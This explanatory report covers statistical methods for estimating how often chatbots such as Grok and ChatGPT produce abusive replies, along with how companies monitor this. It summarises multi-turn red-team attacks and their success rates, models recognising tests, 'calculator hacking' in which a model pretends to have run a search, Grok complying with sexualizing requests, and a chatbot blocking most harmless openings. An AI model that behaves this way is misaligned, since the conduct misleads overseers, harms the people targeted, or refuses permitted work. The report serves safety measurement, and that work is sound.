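Rogan-Gladen and basic prediction-powered inference do worse than ignoring the classifier, because both subtract a large and uncertain number of false alarms to estimate a small amount of abuse. PPI++ avoids this by giving the classifier very little weight, so it also benefits very little from the classifier. The classifier is much more useful for choosing which replies people should read.

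In the last row, people would most likely find no abuse among the 9,060 unflagged replies, but by the rule of three, up to 0.033% of unflagged replies could still be abusive. A cautious researcher would therefore report a range of about 0.095% to 0.13%, which is still narrower than the range from any other method in the table.

#### When the labeled sample is different

Researchers disagree about which correction is safer when the human-labeled outputs aren't a random sample of the ones they want to measure. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen, which they show remains unbiased when the labeled set differs from the target set only in containing more abuse. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case. But their result requires the classifier to have the same recall and false-positive rate in both sets, which almost certainly won't be true if people test it on swearing and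 then use it to count coded antisemitism.

Fiedler found that an LLM judge's error rates can change even when the questions stay the same and only the model answering them changes. When a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, the difference between its recall and false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on one can reverse the comparison. In one of Fiedler's examples, the worse model appeared better with high confidence. Anyone comparing Grok before and after an update should therefore measure the classifier's error rates separately on each version.

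Separate checks need enough labels to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a 2026 paper on evaluating chatbots in conversation, corrected the rates for two conditions separately, using 48 labeled examples for each. The interval for the difference between the rates ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it didn't establish which was higher.

Researchers also disagree about whether to correct for classifier errors at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a 2026 paper on small samples, argues that researchers should never rely on uncorrected labels alone. When the false-positive rate is far below the measured prevalence, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* prefers to monitor the error rates without always applying a correction. The second approach seems reasonable for a company that tracks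 the same rate every day, since a noisy correction could hide a real change. But the company can only know that the false-positive rate is that low if people have labeled many harmless items.

### Reweighting the Delft validation

In Fontana and colleagues' estimate of NSII, the number of missed cases is much less certain than the number of false alarms, because a person checked every conversation their classifier flagged. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 image conversations and left 47,398 unflagged. The validation sample contained 100 from each group, so each flagged conversation in it represents about 26, while each unflagged one represents about 474.

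In the paper's validation table, recall is 0.985 for whether the user requested NSII and 0.983 for whether Grok complied. At this sample size, those figures would correspond to one miss on each label, out of roughly 66 true requests and 59 true cases of compliance. Fontana and colleagues conclude that missed cases are "likely limited", but half of the sample was already flagged, whereas unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by 18 to one in the full collection.

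It isn't clear how many cases of NSII those misses represent, because the reported errors concern single labels and a case needs both. If Qwen3.5 missed a request that Grok didn't fulfill, for example, it got a label wrong but didn't miss a case. The two errors could be one missed case if they occurred in the same conversation, or two if they didn't. The table shows the estimated total for each possibility. This calculation, which is not from the paper, adds the estimated missed cases to the 1,526 confirmed ones. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from reading 100 unflagged conversations.

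| Missed cases among 100 unflagged conversations | Estimated missed cases in total | Prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% to 6.5% |
| 1 | 474 | 4.0% | 3.1% to 8.2% |
| 2 | 948 | 4.9% | 3.3% to 9.7% |

One missed case would lower Qwen3.5's recall across the whole collection from 98% to about 76%. Even with no missed cases, the true prevalence could be twice the published figure. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their detector probably missed some cases.

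The error rates need to be calculated with the weights. If 58 of the 100 flagged conversations were real cases and one of the unflagged ones was, the false-positive rate would be about 30% in the unweighted sample, compared with about 2% in the full collection. Putting the unweighted error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a prevalence of about −36%. The correction works when the sample contains extra abusive conversations, but not when it contains extra flagged ones, because choosing conversations by their flags changes the error rates.

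Checking more unflagged conversations would help a lot. If people read about 930 and found no missed cases, the rule of three would put an upper bound of around 150 on the total missed, or a tenth of the confirmed cases. Unflagged conversations are also the least disturbing for annotators to read. If one in 100 contained NSII, an annotator would see about nine cases in 930 conversations, while the reviewer of the flagged set had to read more than 1,500 cases.

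Researchers could also divide the unflagged conversations by whether they received one positive label or none. Qwen3.5 labeled the request and Grok's compliance separately, and a conversation with one positive label is probably more likely to be a missed case. Reading a larger share of those conversations, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, would give a narrower interval for the same amount of work.

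The estimate that 0.09% of Grok's text replies are toxic can't be reweighted in this way, because the annotators read none of the roughly 400,000 replies that Detoxify did not flag. If one in 1,000 of those were abusive, there would be about 400 more abusive replies, more than the 366 it flagged. To rule out a rate that high, someone would have to read about 3,000 unflagged replies and find no abuse.

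### When people disagree about what counts as abuse

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes and disagree about definitions. The three Delft researchers sometimes disagreed because the original picture was missing or the conversation was too short to interpret. More evidence could settle those disagreements, but not ones about what makes a picture intimate.

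Three reviewers decided the correct label for each validation conversation by majority vote, but only one person confirmed the 1,526 cases. If a stricter reviewer had rejected a fifth of those cases, the prevalence would be 2.4%. If a more lenient reviewer had accepted a fifth of the 1,117 flagged conversations that the actual reviewer rejected, it would be 3.5%. These fractions are hypothetical, but the range they produce is several times wider than the published range of 2.94% to 3.05%.

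*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on whose labels are used as the reference. A language model labeled 23.3% of the posts as educational. A Rogan-Gladen correction based on the study's reference labels lowered the figure to 19.5%. Using only the first annotator's labels gave 12.7%, and using only the second's gave 24.0%. An interval based on either annotator alone wouldn't reflect the annotators' disagreement about what "educational" meant.

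Publishing a separate rate for each definition of abuse would be more informative than averaging the labelers' opinions. For example, Grok's obscene but sympathetic message about floods in Nepal could count under "swearing" but not under "insults a person". Readers could then use the rate that answers their question.

Labelers also tend to miss things that they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies an error that most people make.

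Readers surely recognize obvious threats more easily than students recognize cancerous cells, so the miss rate for abuse may be much lower. But missing rare cases is still a problem for anyone who reads hundreds of unflagged conversations in a row. Epping and colleagues found that labelers missed fewer rare cases when half of the practice items with feedback were positive, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Researchers checking unflagged conversations could mix in some known cases of abuse, then leave those out of the count.

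*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that the risk of detecting a difference that doesn't exist can be greatest when an LLM judge scores high on standard measures of agreement with people. A few errors in the same direction can distort a comparison more than many errors that cancel out.

### Repeat users

Most formulas for confidence intervals assume that cases are independent. The cases in the Delft data clearly aren't, since nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526. If one of those users had taken a five-week break from X, the count could have fallen by more than 30.

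The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If all the cases were independent, the variance of the count would be about 1,526 and the standard deviation, its square root, would be about 39. When cases are grouped by user, each user instead adds the square of their number of cases to the variance. The 669 users with one case each together add 669, the nine most active users add at least 10,600, and the other 161 repeat users add at least 1,860. The total is about 13,100, which gives a standard deviation of about 115, almost three times as large.

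The 95% confidence interval for the confirmed cases alone would then be about 2.6% to 3.5%, instead of 2.9% to 3.2%. It could be wider, because the calculation assumes that cases were split equally among the nine users and equally among the 161. Any inequality within either group would increase the variance.

Researchers need the wider interval if they want to predict the prevalence in another month, when different people may be active. If they want the prevalence in those five weeks only, repeated appearances by the same users wouldn't matter, provided each conversation was an independent random draw. But the Delft accounts collected about twenty recent conversations at a time, so someone editing one picture after another could appear several times in a single batch.

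With the full data, researchers could use a cluster bootstrap. They would repeatedly draw users at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the prevalence from all of those users' conversations. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, resamples 82 papers instead of users. It also varies the classifier's estimated recall and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both the sample and the classifier's error rates.

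CIR also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse in its data from January 7. In the Delft data, though, repeat users add much less uncertainty than the cases Qwen3.5 may have missed, so checking a thousand unflagged conversations would probably improve the estimate more than collecting data for another five weeks.

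## Can the rate be estimated before release, or without access to private chats?

The rate can be estimated before release or without access to private chats if the abuse isn't too rare, but the estimates are rough. OpenAI replayed old conversations with newer models to estimate how often three versions of ChatGPT would produce harassment and hate. Each estimate was within a factor of two of the rate OpenAI measured in use. Outsiders who replay public chats are typically off by a factor of about three. The most familiar safety test, in which researchers attack a chatbot with hostile prompts, doesn't estimate how often abuse occurs in everyday use.

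### What a success rate under attack measures

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill, including hatred and the bullying of children. They used one language model to attack the chatbots and another to score the replies. The attacking model opened each conversation harmlessly, then pressed for harmful content over as many as 20 turns. It succeeded in 145 of 420 attempts, or 35%.

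This doesn't mean that chatbots misbehave in a third of conversations, because the researchers designed all 420 attempts to make them misbehave. The prevalence of harmful conversations also depends on how often real users do this:

prevalence = share of conversations that are attacks × success rate + share that are not × failure rate in those

At a 35% success rate, attacks like these add 0.35 harmful conversations per 100,000 if they make up one conversation in 100,000, and 35 if they make up one in 1,000. The audit can't show which frequency is closer to the truth. It also didn't measure the failure rate in ordinary conversations, such as the one in which Yuanbao insulted a programmer. Steel and colleagues say they simulated a determined user, not one naively asking for information.

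The 35% is also an average over seven systems, whose success rates range from 2% to 67%. Each system counts about equally, regardless of how many people use it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to automated attacks in general. Searching for prompts that work is a good way to find severe failures, but it discards the information needed to estimate their probability.

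A high success rate is still a useful warning, because it indicates how much abuse would follow if many people tried. A few dozen test requests in December 2025 could have shown that Grok would sexualize pictures of people, but not that it would soon post millions of them.

#### The app and the developer interface

Researchers often test chatbots through the API, the interface that software developers use, because it is easier to automate than an app. The results may not apply to what the public uses. In the Canadian audit, the same attacks succeeded 62% of the time through ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time in its app. The app may have had better safeguards, but it also mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so the researchers couldn't tell which caused the difference. Gemini's rates were similar, at 62% and 67%.

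Meta AI's app had a success rate of only 5%, but it blocked 87% of the conversations, usually at the harmless opening message. A chatbot that refuses nearly everything will score well on a test like this.

Single tests are unreliable too. Steel and colleagues tried each combination of system, language and target up to three times, and in 27% of the combinations some attempts succeeded while others failed. An average can also hide changes. When Google replaced one Gemini model with another, the overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but the number of successful attempts to get help with bullying children rose from one in six to six in six.

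### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An estimate of everyday abuse has to start from everyday conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
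2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. LLM judges label the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judges label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of ChatGPT's "Thinking" models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which reason before they answer. It covered 20 categories of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about the use of tools. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Rates may differ in the excluded conversations.

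Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones, but at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

#### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way, so any sensible guess will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a prediction that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

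The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the actual rate of a category of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed the test, so it couldn't show any change.

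But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts were right in 16.

The simulation did not predict rates better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. On the 11 categories of harmful content, which include harassment and hate, the two methods' total scores were almost equal.

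The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the main difference. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

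OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release, then replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The March predictions weren't more accurate than the previous rates either.

#### Harassment and hate

OpenAI defines harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group, and counts it as hate when it targets a protected class. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies.

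| Category and model | Previous model's rate | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Hate, GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

All three times, the simulation came closer to the actual rate of hate than the previous rate did. It would have given OpenAI some warning that hate would increase with GPT-5.4, but not that the rate would more than double.

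For harassment, the prediction was a little over half the actual rate each time, an error consistent enough to correct. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 prediction by the average shortfall for the two earlier models gives about 68, which is closer to the actual 63.4 than the raw prediction or the previous rate. Two earlier releases are limited evidence for a correction, but OpenAI will have more with every release.

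Together, harassment and hate made up about 0.1% of GPT-5.4's replies. The similarity to the 0.09% of Grok's replies that Detoxify flagged as toxic means little because the definitions and classifiers differ. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT insults the person using it, since it can include insults that a user requested about someone else.

False alarms could account for much of a rate this low. Comparing forecasts with outcomes wouldn't reveal them, because the same judges label both. Similarly, a judge that can't detect coded antisemitism will miss it both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

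The simulation may also miss abuse that builds up gradually, because it regenerates only one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model stayed calm while the user swore at it, the simulation can't show whether the new model would have escalated over several turns, as Lancaster University researchers found ChatGPT can do. In early experiments, OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that might not hold for hostile conversations, which are a small part of the total.

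### Replaying public chats

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its users got free access to the models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in the rewritten replies with the rates in OpenAI's own data. The estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within about a factor of ten of the actual rate. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.65.

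If a WildChat test gives a rate of 30 per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be 10 or 90, and it might be as low as 3 or as high as 300. An outsider could use that estimate to tell whether the rate of hateful replies is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but not to detect that it doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat tests correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

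Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps, as for the other categories. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The shortage of agentic tasks matters less for estimating insults than for estimating lies about tools, but short conversations are also a poor source of drawn-out arguments.

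Real outsiders' estimates would probably be off by more than threefold. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and ran the models with the company's full set of safeguards. An outsider using the API might test something noticeably different from the app, as the Canadian audit found. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but hiding it should matter less for abuse, which is visible in the reply.

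OpenAI has checked the method only against its own models, and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll also used it to rank 15 models from four companies, but they had no data on how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

### Private chats and public threads

Neither study tested whether rates from private chats apply to a chatbot that replies in public, and there are good reasons to think they don't. Someone who calls on Grok in a thread often wants other people to see the answer. The users who requested vulgar posts about football clubs were performing for an audience and copying each other. People who contributed to WildChat knew that strangers might later read their chats, but they had no audience at the time.

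If a chatbot complies with 20% of requests to insult someone, and these make up 0.1% of prompts in private and 2% in public, the same model will produce 20 such insults per 100,000 replies in private and 400 in public. Researchers who knew how common these requests were in each setting could estimate the public rate from private chats by giving the requests more weight. But the model might also comply more readily in public, where it can imitate abuse already in the thread, as xAI said Grok did in July 2025.

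Replaying public threads would be better. Researchers already have large collections of Grok's conversations, including the threads that Migliarini and colleagues gathered. They could remove Grok's last reply from each thread and have a newer version of Grok write another. Outsiders could also check the forecast against Grok's real replies, which are public, unlike ChatGPT's.

The main obstacles for outside researchers would be deleted posts and differences between the Grok available to developers and the one on X, which has its own system prompt. xAI doesn't face these obstacles, since it could run the real system on complete threads before every release.

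Even a perfect simulation would predict only the share of replies that are abusive, not the total number of abusive replies, which also depends on how many people use the chatbot. Replaying Grok's image requests from December 2025 could have produced a reasonable estimate of the share of January's pictures that were sexualized, but it wouldn't have predicted the surge in their number.

### Failures too rare to sample

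A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of this kind of simulation at about one in 200,000 messages. People were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and at that volume a failure at the limit would happen 12,500 times a day. OpenAI therefore recommends the method to supplement adversarial tests, not replace them.

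Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from prompts that haven't yet produced them. A prompt that gets a polite reply once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting an abusive one. The researchers measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test prompt. They then track how the highest value grows as they test more prompts, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

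The calculation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S, the share of prompts that score above ψ, should fall roughly along a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

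The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n prompts, the riskiest should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b) ÷ a. Here is a hypothetical example:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one gets an abusive reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Extrapolated |
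| 100,000 | 2% | Extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Extrapolated |

These percentages are for the single riskiest prompt, so they are not prevalences. The same line can also estimate the share of prompts that exceed a given level of risk, which is closer to a prevalence.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This measure is less suitable for abuse, because an insult can be worded in many ways.

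The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts people will use after release. A new feature or a popular trick for getting around safeguards would break that assumption. The line also has to stay straight far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from a million test prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages would require a factor of 2,500.

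#### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report the most relevant test for abuse in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tried, in one example by a factor of about 60.

A likely reason is that real prompts are more varied than the ones Jones and colleagues used, which a language model wrote on request. If the riskiest kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the other kinds. Developers can't fix this by always adding a safety margin. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried other measures of risk on WildChat, the forecast was too high for some and too low for others, and for some measures the direction of the error changed with the size of the test set.

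*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do the first step, measuring each prompt's risk, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model over and over. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weights each reply to undo the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The method can measure any harmful reply that a judge recognizes, not just one sentence.

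They found that when one prompt asked for ways to demean someone over their gender, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 7 million chance of giving a harmful reply. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to about one in 700. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore badly misjudge the risk from people who phrase the same request differently.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among unseen prompts quite accurately, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every request in the unseen set also appeared, worded differently, in the set they had measured. Their method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which OpenAI and xAI have for their own models but an outsider testing ChatGPT doesn't.

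Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches one level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches the next, four such steps give a probability of one in 10,000 without testing tens of thousands of prompts. They have tried the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, but not on abuse. The prompts are also artificial, because a mathematical procedure assembles them from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a failure will happen in real use.

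## How do companies watch for abusive patterns, and what have they reported?

AI companies check many requests and replies automatically during a conversation and review some stored conversations afterward, but they publish few of the results. OpenAI's research on deployment simulation gives rates of harassment and hate, which appear to be the only figures an AI company has published on how often its chatbot's everyday replies are abusive. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reported how many users seem distressed or how many conversations could mislead someone. The best-documented monitoring system belongs to Pinterest, an image-sharing platform.

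### One reply's path through a monitoring system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter, and after the fourth round of corrections the chatbot calls them worthless. Companies' monitoring systems differ, but many have most of the stages below.

Before the chatbot answers, a classifier checks the request. It can block a prompt that asks for a sexualized picture of a real person, or send a sensitive message to a different model. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI was routing messages with signs of acute distress to particular models. This check won't help the person with the cover letter, because they asked for nothing harmful.

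Another classifier checks the reply and should catch an insult as plain as this one. But it has to work quickly, and blocking many harmless replies will annoy users, so developers have reason to make it act only when abuse is fairly obvious. It can easily miss an insult that depends on context, such as Grok's "every damn time" remark about a woman's surname.

If the insult gets through, the company may still find it in stored conversations. A slower, more capable LLM judge can reread conversations that the earlier checks scored as borderline, and staff can read some of those. The company also needs to review a random sample of the rest to learn what the checks miss, but that sample is unlikely to include any particular reply. If the company reviews 10,000 of its ten million daily replies, it has a one in 1,000 chance of finding this insult.

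Users might also report a reply, which can reveal kinds of abuse that no classifier looks for, but only if the user objects. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People are more likely to complain when a chatbot insults them, but someone who asks Grok to undress a stranger won't report it for complying.

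Software can then group similar cases. An insult about a cover letter looks like an accident on its own, but finding 200 insults that all follow repeated corrections suggests a common cause. When a group grows quickly or an estimated rate passes a threshold, an engineer receives an alert. Lowering the threshold speeds up the response but produces more false alarms.

Finally, engineers try to fix the problem by changing the chatbot's instructions, training or filters. They should then rerun the original conversation many times. They should also test other conversations, because a filter that blocks the word "worthless" would stop this reply without making the chatbot less hostile.

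### Why flagged cases don't give a rate

The number of flags depends on the classifier as well as on the amount of abuse. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 abusive replies in March and 800 in April. In March, the classifier catches 30% of them and wrongly flags 200 harmless replies, for a total of 500 flags. Engineers then make it more sensitive, and in April it catches 60% and wrongly flags 600 harmless replies, for a total of 1,080. Flags have more than doubled even though abuse has fallen by a fifth.

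A change in what users talk about can have the same effect. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a language model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged résumés and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. If users switched from novels to role-play, the number of flags could fall without any improvement in safety.

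User reports have similar problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures violations of its policies. It reports only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to violating content. Many people don't report the violating content they see, some because they were looking for it.

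### Counting views instead of posts

Social media companies were measuring harmful content before chatbots became popular. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the share of all content views that go to material that breaks its rules. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. Both companies base their estimates on samples that reviewers check.

Platforms count views because a harmful post that nobody sees does less damage than one that spreads. If a platform removes 1,000 violating posts before anyone sees them, they add nothing to its prevalence. If one other post gets 5,000 of the day's ten million views before the platform removes it, that day's prevalence is 0.05%.

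A view-based rate doesn't show how many people were exposed, since those 5,000 views could come from 5,000 people or from a few hundred who kept returning. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring "user reach", the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item, but they leave the details to future work.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has run its system every day for over a year, covering several policies. For each policy, it estimates the share of a day's views that went to violating posts, which it calls pins:

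prevalence = views of violating pins ÷ views of all pins

Pinterest logs the number of views for each pin, but tens of millions of pins can be in circulation on one day, too many to check. It therefore draws a random sample that favors pins with many views and pins that its safety classifiers score as risky.

In a simple version, each pin's weight is its number of views multiplied by its risk score. A pin with 10,000 views and a score of 0.1 has a weight of 1,000, only slightly more than the 900 for a pin with 1,000 views and a score of 0.9. For each pin, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the pins with the smallest results. Pins with larger weights tend to get smaller results, but every viewed pin has some chance of selection. If a new pin has no risk score yet, Pinterest gives it a typical one, such as the day's median, so that it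 isn't left out.

Pinterest then weights each sampled pin to correct for its chance of selection. The risk scores affect only which pins are sampled, not whether a pin counts as a violation. For three policies, sampling with the scores produced a share of violating pins about 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone did. Pinterest therefore needs far fewer labels for an equally precise estimate.

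#### Checking the labels

For each sampled pin, an LLM judge receives the picture or video frames, the title and description, and the written policy, and returns a label with a short reason and a confidence score. Pinterest tests the judge on a gold set, which is made up of pins that its policy specialists have labeled, and starts publishing a metric internally only if the judge does well enough. After that, people check a random sample of each day's labels, and Pinterest periodically retests the judge on an updated gold set.

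On these gold sets, the judge came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy and about 0.5% of their F1 score. It costs about 95% less than human review and finishes within a day, so Pinterest can measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. But similar overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar false-positive rate.

#### Intervals and alerts

Each daily estimate has a 95% confidence interval. For alerts, Pinterest compares seven-day averages to smooth out daily noise. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from the policy's average prevalence. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.1%, a 6% rise would bring it to 0.106%. The system alerts an on-call employee if a weekly change exceeds the minimum it can detect.

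Dobi and colleagues report that for many policies, inconsistent labeling and changes in what people post cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Labeling more pins wouldn't address those causes, so they recommend improving the judge's instructions and having people check selected cases.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders know how small a change the company can detect but not how much harmful content its users see.

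### What would change for a chatbot

Pinterest can wait a day for views of a pin to accumulate, but a private chatbot reply is usually new and has one reader, so the rate per view is nearly the same as the rate per reply. The two rates can differ widely for Grok's public replies, so xAI would need to measure both.

The judge would also need to read the whole conversation, because "You're worthless" might be a line from a play the user asked the chatbot to write. Reading whole conversations costs more, and privacy limits who can check the judge's labels. A chatbot company may also use one of its own models to grade another, and both could miss the same kinds of abuse.

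The biggest difference between Pinterest and a chatbot company is how each can fix a problem. Pinterest can prevent further views by removing a pin, but deleting a private chatbot reply does little good once the user has read it. The chatbot company has to change the model, its instructions or its filters before more users receive similar replies, so it needs to notice new problems quickly.

Suppose a company labels 10,000 random replies a day, and 0.1% of them are usually abusive. By Pinterest's formula, it could reliably detect a week-to-week change of about 47% or more. If the rate rose to 1% for 16 hours, the length of time Grok's faulty update was active in July 2025, the weekly average would nearly double. The company would probably get an alert, but perhaps not until the episode was over.

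Hourly checks would be faster. The company would label about 417 replies an hour, and most hours would include no abuse. An alert triggered by four abusive replies in an hour would give a false alarm about once every seven weeks. During the episode, the alert would have about a 60% chance of going off each hour, so the company would probably know within two hours.

This illustration assumes the judge never makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would raise about four false flags in a typical hour, and the alert would go off constantly. The company would need a more precise judge or a quick human check of each flag.

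### Finding patterns that nobody named in advance

Sampling for a known kind of abuse won't reveal a kind that nobody has defined. Anthropic built Clio, the tool that Tamkin and colleagues describe, partly to find unexpected patterns without having staff read users' conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
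2. The software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The software arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

Clio normally discards groups of chats that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% into the right category.

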